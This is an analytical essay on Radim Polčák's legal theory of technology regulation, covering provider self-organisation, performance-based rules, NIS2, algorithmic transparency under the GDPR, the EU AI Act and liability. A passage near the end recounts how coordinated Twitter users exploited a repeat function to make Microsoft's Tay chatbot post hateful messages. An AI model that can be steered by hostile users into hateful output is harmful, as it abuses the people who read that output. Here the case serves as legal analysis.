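Polčák rejects the term "self-regulation", which many people would use for providers' rules, as a contradiction in terms. Regulation in his sense needs an authority outside the system it regulates. When the members of a system make the rules among themselves, he calls it self-organisation. His example is the early internet, which he likens to Ovid's golden age, when people kept faith without laws or judges. He says that, technical rules aside, nobody was in charge, yet users behaved with remarkable decency.

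Polčák considers the objection that all law is self-organisation because it comes from society. He answers that natural lawyers place the ultimate source of law outside society, and that even Kelsen's basic norm stands outside the legal system. This reply is weak because it relies on theories that a sceptic need not accept. The supposed contradiction also disappears in ordinary usage, where "self" refers to a profession or an industry. A bar association, for example, has authority over each lawyer even though lawyers run it. Jakub Míšek, who has written with Polčák, sees no difficulty here. His lecture slides, *Právní regulace technologií* (2019), list self-regulation among the flexible methods of regulating and give the media and professional chambers as examples.

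The distinction is still useful when a large platform says that it regulates itself. The platform writes the rules and its users have to follow them, so in Polčák's terms this is simply regulation by a private authority.

### Legislating ahead of technology

Polčák has long opposed writing statutes earlier as a way to close the gaps that service providers fill. According to Hurdík, he argued in his 2012 book that nobody can regulate future uses of technology because nobody can foresee them. He thought it broadly right that engineers develop a technology first and lawyers assess its uses afterwards. Hurdík objected that harmful uses, some of them extremely serious, would then always be ahead of the law.

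Polčák and several co-authors, including Míšek, argued in the law journal *Právník* in 2019 that attempts to anticipate technical development have ended badly. Míšek illustrates this in his slides with a 1991 Czechoslovak statute, in effect since January 1992, that protects the topographies of semiconductor products (the layout of the circuits on a chip). By 2019 it had protected seven products, all of whose protection had expired, and Míšek calls it a dead institution.

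The statute was a waste of effort, but it is doubtful evidence against forward-looking legislation. The United States had passed a similar law in 1984, and the European Community had followed in 1986, in response to chip makers' complaints about copying. Czechoslovakia was adopting a foreign solution to an existing problem, though it had few chips to protect. The case shows the danger of tying a legal right to one product of one industry. Hurdík's objection would stand even if most forward-looking rules failed.

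Míšek also acknowledges a drawback of waiting, which is that by the time legislators react, people have often come to rely, reasonably, on some makeshift arrangement. He gives the example of *White-Smith v. Apollo*, a 1908 case about whether the perforated rolls that operated player pianos infringed the copyright in the songs. The US Supreme Court held that they did not, because people could not read the rolls as music, and Congress had to change the law the following year.

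### Results instead of methods

Polčák's remedy is the performance-based rule, which sets a required result and lets the regulated party decide how to achieve it. He and his co-authors see this approach in cybersecurity and data protection law. It fits his theory of definition authorities, because they know their systems and legislators do not. The state can give a provider a goal, and the provider turns it into binding rules for its own service, so the legislator need not predict which technology the provider will use.

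Míšek finds the idea in the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner but did not prescribe how to build. Modern goals vary in precision. A rule may require an aircraft to be airworthy, or a car's brakes to stop it from 35 km/h within six metres. A vaguer goal leaves more freedom to innovate but makes it harder to know whether one has complied.

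Míšek draws on the American scholar Cary Coglianese for examples of performance-based rules that failed. American law required medicine bottles that 85% of children could not open within five minutes. In the figures Míšek gives, 70% of older women and 40% of older men could not open them either. Airbags passed tests with dummies and then killed children. New Zealand set performance standards for buildings but did too little to check them or hold anyone responsible for the results, and many buildings leaked. Volkswagen sold diesel engines that met the emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road, for seven years by Míšek's count. In each case the test left something out or nobody checked properly. Performance-based rules therefore shift work from writing rules to monitoring, which may cost the state more than it saves.

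Performance-based rules also differ from what Polčák calls smart regulation. A performance-based rule leaves the method open, while a smart rule still prescribes conduct but uses live data to apply the rule more efficiently. Míšek, who credits the term to Polčák, mentions the Czech system that reported shops' sales to the tax authority as they happened, Uber's arrangement in Estonia and electronic road signs. A speed limit that falls when sensors detect heavy traffic is a smart rule in this sense, because the authority uses live data to set a limit that drivers must still obey. The 2024 textbook *Právo informačních technologií*, by Polčák, Loutocký and colleagues, also treats the two approaches separately.

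### Trusting providers after all

Polčák now wants providers to write more rules, despite his 2013 warning. The two positions are compatible up to a point. In 2013 he was alarmed that providers chose the ends as well as the means, and under a performance-based rule the state chooses the ends. He had also seen provider-made rules work. In 2009 he observed that ICANN took its responsibilities very seriously without any threat of punishment, and that contracts and arbitrators' decisions had produced most of the law on generic domain names such as those ending in .com.

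But service providers can still put efficiency first when they choose the means. If the law tells a forum to keep out illegal abuse, the cheapest method may be a crude filter that meets this goal but also deletes users' lawful comments. To prevent this, the legislator has to add a second goal, such as protecting lawful speech, and check that both are met. Polčák's remedy is consistent with his warning only where the state can do that.

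The EU's second directive on network and information security (NIS2), adopted in 2022, illustrates the difficulty. It requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. The directive sets no measurable level of security, although this wording sounds performance-based. It obliges organisations to analyse their risks, adopt policies and report serious incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Míšek, following Coglianese, would call much of this management-based regulation, which requires a company to plan and assess its own activity. He recommends it where flexibility is necessary but the state cannot effectively check results. The GDPR's impact assessments are of the same type. Cybersecurity and data protection, the two fields that Polčák and his co-authors offer as models,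 thus depend heavily on a method that legislators choose when they cannot measure performance.

NIS2 also leaves less to the regulated party than the theory implies. The directive itself lists ten areas that every organisation must cover, including backups, the security of suppliers and, where appropriate, logging in with more than one proof of identity. In October 2024 the European Commission added detailed technical requirements for cloud services, search engines, social networks and other digital providers. According to the theory, these providers are definition authorities, and their expertise should make such detail unnecessary.

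Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for failing to do so in full. In May 2025 it sent a further formal warning to 19 of them, including the Czech Republic. The Czech statute took effect in November 2025, more than a year late. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to clarify the directive and make compliance easier for about 28,700 companies.

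The amendments are better evidence about performance-based rules than the delays are, because member states are often late with directives of every kind. Companies that have to decide for themselves what is "appropriate" want to know in advance whether a regulator will agree, and the Commission has had to supply some of the certainty that the open wording left out. Counts of national laws and affected companies do not show whether NIS2 has made networks safer.

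## Algorithms and artificial intelligence

Performance-based rules rely on providers to understand their own systems. Machine learning weakens that assumption, because developers often cannot say why a trained system gives the answers it does. Polčák wrote as early as 2013 about machines that produce legal results, when programmers still wrote the rules for most of them.

### The law-making machine

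The third "minute" of the essay on Knapp concerns what Polčák calls a *stroj na právo*, a law-making machine. Such a machine takes in data, or collects them through its own sensors, and produces a new legal result that a person or another machine can apply. A database in which a judge looks up a statute is only an aid. His example of a law-making machine is an electronic road toll system, which records the facts that create a duty to pay, calculates the toll and informs whoever owes it. The machine officially decides nothing because it has no legal authority, but Polčák says that in practice people merely sign off its results, with neither the will nor the ability to check them.

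The EU Court of Justice later took a similar view of credit scores. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German company calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The GDPR therefore still protects the applicant when a bank employee signs the final decision.

Polčák thought that law-making machines could neither go beyond their inputs nor cope with the complexity of law. He believed that even programs that monitor their own success and adjust stay within the structure someone has given them. Human beings, in his view, have a mysterious, "divine" ability to create information that does not follow from what they already know. He explained the difference through the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, whom he summarised as saying that practical knowledge comes from applying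 logic to experience, while theoretical knowledge is original. He accepted that a machine could answer most everyday legal questions, and that a powerful enough one could in theory process every formal source of law. But he held that it would never create a new type of legal information.

A case from mathematics tests the claim about originality. In September 2026, according to Český rozhlas Plus' *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026), OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of drawing on his work and refusing him credit. The journalist Petr Koubský said on the programme that nobody knew who should get the money.

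The agents went beyond their inputs if that means establishing something nobody had established before. If it means reaching a conclusion that doesn't follow from what one already has, no mathematician has done it either, since every proof follows from accepted axioms. Buckmaster's complaint doesn't answer this objection, because human mathematicians also build on other people's ideas, and Polčák wrote in the essay that nobody creates information without the support of a society. He could reply that a proof is only practical knowledge in Oakeshott's sense and that people chose the question, but then very little work in mathematics would count as original, and his claim would only be about who picks the problems.

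None of this shows that a machine can apply justice. Mathematicians agree in advance on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check one line by line, but nobody has such a test for a just judgment. Polčák's own argument that machines cannot apply justice is weak. He reasons that people cannot describe justice, any more than an ant can describe the anthill, and so cannot program a machine to apply it. This holds only if a programmer has to write out the machine's rules. Machine-learning systems recognise faces although nobody can say exactly how to tell one face from another. Polčák himself observes in a footnote that the very simple parts of cellular automata, a kind of program, can together produce patterns of technical or aesthetic interest. He gives no reason why justice could not arise in an artificial system in the same way.

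A better reason for doubt is that there is no agreed collection of just decisions for a machine to learn from. A machine trained on past judgments would learn what judges did, including their mistakes.

Polčák also thought that a machine would lack the general culture that lawyers bring to hard cases. He notes that American judges sometimes support their reasoning with poetry, religious texts or philosophy. This point is less convincing now, because language models learn from such texts.

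By 2024 he was treating these tools as a practical matter for the courts. In *Umělá inteligence v justici* ("Artificial Intelligence in the Justice System"), an article for a judges' magazine, Polčák (2024) compared their spread to that of online services in the 1990s, when people had some experience of the technology but could not predict which uses would last. He insisted that judges could not dismiss the subject as futurology and ignore it until they retired. A book chapter from the same year, *Zpracování judikatury prostřednictvím informačních technologií* (Polčák 2024), discusses generative and predictive tools for working with case law.

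### The right to know an algorithm's logic

A court or bank that uses an algorithm must still obey the law, and someone must be able to check that it does. *Procedural and Institutional Backing of Transparency in Algorithmic Processing of Rights* (Polčák, 2019) begins with Fuller's last requirement of legality, that officials must follow the declared rules. Polčák distinguishes two ways of checking an algorithm against this standard. A human can review an individual decision, or the algorithm can be transparent enough for someone to judge it as a whole. The article deals with the second.

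The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). Polčák cites Article 12, the number of the equivalent article in the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. He imagines a woman whose loan application an algorithm has rejected, and considers three interpretations of her right.

She might receive general information about the factors the algorithm considers. But neither she nor an independent reviewer could tell from this list whether the algorithm complies with, say, the ban on discrimination. She might instead receive the source code, though copyright and trade secrets make this unlikely. She would then have to interpret the code alone or trust an explanation she could not check against it. Or she might be allowed to test the algorithm by feeding in data and observing the results. An ordinary person could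 learn nothing useful this way without "an army of boffins" and a supercomputer. Polčák concludes that the provision states a principle and gives her no definite right. If a court ordered the lender to provide information on the logic, the lender would not know how to comply.

In a very similar case in Vienna, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that the company owed her meaningful information about the logic behind the rating. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling then declined to act because it thought the company had already told her enough.

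In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

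This is a fourth reading, which Polčák did not consider. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed it in 2017 as "counterfactual explanations". A bank might tell the applicant that it refused her with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. She can dispute or act on this without understanding the code. Polčák was right that the text of the GDPR was too vague to enforce. He hoped that courts might draw more specific rights from it, and the ruling does so.

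The ruling does not resolve his worry about discrimination. An applicant who learns that she needed a higher income does not learn whether a man would have needed the same. Finding out requires comparing the results for many applicants, which an authority can do without reading the code. Testing inputs and outputs is therefore more promising than Polčák allowed, provided that the applicant does not have to do it herself.

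He was also too pessimistic about how much researchers can find out. He wrote in 2019 that even an army of boffins could not read an algorithm produced by machine learning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identified Texas and then arrived at Austin. The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried. Showing that a system treats two groups of borrowers equally would take much more than tracing a few such steps.

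Lenders may not need opaque systems. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough for people to read. Her team had entered such a model in a competition on lending data run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and found it about as accurate as the opaque alternatives. Polčák assumes that the law must treat all but the simplest algorithms as black boxes or nearly so. In lending, at least, companies often use opaque models by choice, and the law could discourage them from doing so.

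### Street View and Ponder Stibbons

Polčák argues that a right can fail in practice because legislators provide no procedure for enforcing it. For example, cyberstalking is almost impossible to prove without telecommunications traffic data, so a law against it would be practically unenforceable in a country that denied investigators all access to that data. A right can also fail because no institution can use the existing procedures.

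He gives Google Street View as an example of this. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated whether the cars that photographed streets had also collected the content of wireless traffic. It could prove this for unsecured networks but found no evidence about secured ones. The FCC asked for a copy of the data, and Google answered that no authority needed to examine Americans' communications to resolve the matter. The FCC fined the company $25,000 for obstructing the investigation. Polčák adds that more pressure might have achieved little, because Google could have delivered a huge volume of raw binary data or said that it had deleted everything.

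The case is poor evidence for his conclusion that legislation cannot repair this kind of failure. The FCC lacked the data because Google refused to provide them, and a fine of $25,000 gave the company little reason to comply. The French data protection authority obtained the data that Google had collected in France, found passwords and parts of e-mails in them, and fined the company €100,000 in 2011. An institution with sufficient powers and technical staff could therefore investigate such cases.

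Polčák takes his model of a capable institution from the comic fantasy novels of Terry Pratchett. Ponder Stibbons, a young wizard, has built a computer called Hex that runs on ants. Even he does not know exactly what happens inside it, but he has the authority to declare it faulty and repair it. Because of his intelligence, experience and character, people trust him to sense when a result is wrong. He does not explain himself, since nobody would understand him.

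Polčák adopts only part of this. Real developers are not always as able or as available as Stibbons, and the rule of law requires a minimum account of what someone is doing to the machine and why. But he wants technically competent people to help check algorithms even if they hold no public office. He also thinks the law will have to accept some findings of illegality without complete reasons. In a footnote he compares these to official warnings about telecommunications equipment, which he says are often well founded even though security authorities cannot point to a particular chip or line of code.

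His first proposal is sensible, and courts already hear expert witnesses. The second risks adding another black box. A lender that loses its licence because an expert sensed a fault is in much the same position as an applicant whom the lender's algorithm rejected, because neither has been given reasons to answer. Polčák calls this limit on review highly problematic and leaves it to further research. In 2013 he distinguished lawyers from machines by their intuition, and here he relies on intuition again to supervise machines. But a suspicion can justify opening an investigation without being enough to decide it. Stibbons could decide which systems an authority should test, and the authority could base its decision on the results.

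### Regulating a technology or its uses

The second edition of the textbook by Polčák and colleagues, published in December 2024, includes a chapter called *Umělá inteligence* ("Artificial Intelligence"). The chapter is unsigned, and the book's biographical notes (*O autorovi / autorech*) do not assign chapters to its fourteen authors. Polčák is a plausible author, since the chapter's main example comes from his article on AI in the courts, which is cited in a footnote. But Míšek also works on AI regulation, so it is safer to treat the chapter as the textbook's position than as Polčák's own.

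The chapter describes autonomous systems, whose operating rules come from machine learning and not directly from a programmer. People get a dog for company and a car to drive, but an autonomous lawnmower is meant to work without its owner's attention. Its programmer writes instructions for learning a task, and the system then develops its own operating code from data. This code is a complex set of settings for an enormous number of variables, which the chapter compares to neurons in the brain. Scientists can observe the activity of neurons but cannot say what algorithm they follow.

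The chapter's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In the chapter's account, Microsoft programmed Tay to learn what users liked from popular tweets and to adjust its own tweets according to the reactions they received. Tay began to post many hateful messages. Microsoft withdrew it and tried to repair it, but it behaved even worse, so Microsoft switched it off. The chapter argues that the programmers contributed nothing to the hatred, which came from the data, and that Tay would have learned to write well about Greek philosophy if Twitter's users had preferred elegant essays on that subject.

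Microsoft explained the failure differently. Two days after the launch, its research executive Peter Lee wrote that some users had coordinated an attack on a weakness the company had overlooked. Some of the worst tweets came from a function that let users make Tay repeat whatever they typed, which was a design decision and quite easy to explain. Tay therefore shows that developers have to expect hostile users, but it is weak evidence for the claim that nobody can explain what a learning system does.

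The chapter then reports a dispute over what the law should regulate. Some scholars wanted rules for AI as a technology because of its special character and wide-ranging risks. Others replied that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is not dangerous in itself, and that legislators should regulate its risky uses instead. When a Czech research project asked five experts to review the first draft of the EU's AI Act, only one objected to regulating the technology. According to the chapter, the others accepted it because the draft placed only light duties on the broadest and least risky group of systems. Strict duties began with high-risk uses, and the draft banned a few uses.

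The final Act of 2024 keeps this structure and adds duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The chapter concludes that the Act in effect reflects both sides' views. Regulating uses makes sense for a lawnmower, but less so for a general-purpose model, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Polčák's view that nobody can foresee the uses of a technology strengthens the case for placing some duties on the model's developer.

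Polčák thinks that the Act came too soon. e15's interview with him, *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák*, summarises his complaint that the EU was amending the Act before it could apply. This is true of the rules for high-risk systems, but the first bans had applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amendment also bans one use of AI, producing fake nude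 images of real people, from 2 December 2026.

### Liability for autonomous systems

In *Odpovědnost umělé inteligence a informační útvary bez právní subjektivity* (Polčák 2018), Polčák considers liability for harm caused by autonomous systems and whether such systems need special legislation. He also discusses trusts for holding data. The European Parliament had suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Masaryk University also lists a 2021 piece by Polčák on the legal personality of autonomous systems, in a volume honouring Hurdík.

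According to the textbook, existing rules on machines and animals may not suit autonomous systems, because people often buy these systems for their independence. But this could equally justify strict liability, since whoever profits from a machine that needs no supervision can fairly be made to pay when it goes wrong.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. epravo.cz's *Kdo nese odpovědnost za umělou inteligenci?* (2024) presents it as an attempt to settle who should pay, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI system or claim compensation from it. The proposal would have helped injured people obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The textbook treated it as one of the two main EU laws on AI. Two months after the book appeared, the Commission announced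 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It formally withdrew it in October 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive serves part of the same purpose. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption, so an injured person can win without anyone explaining how the system works. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not an algorithm's unfair refusal of a loan.
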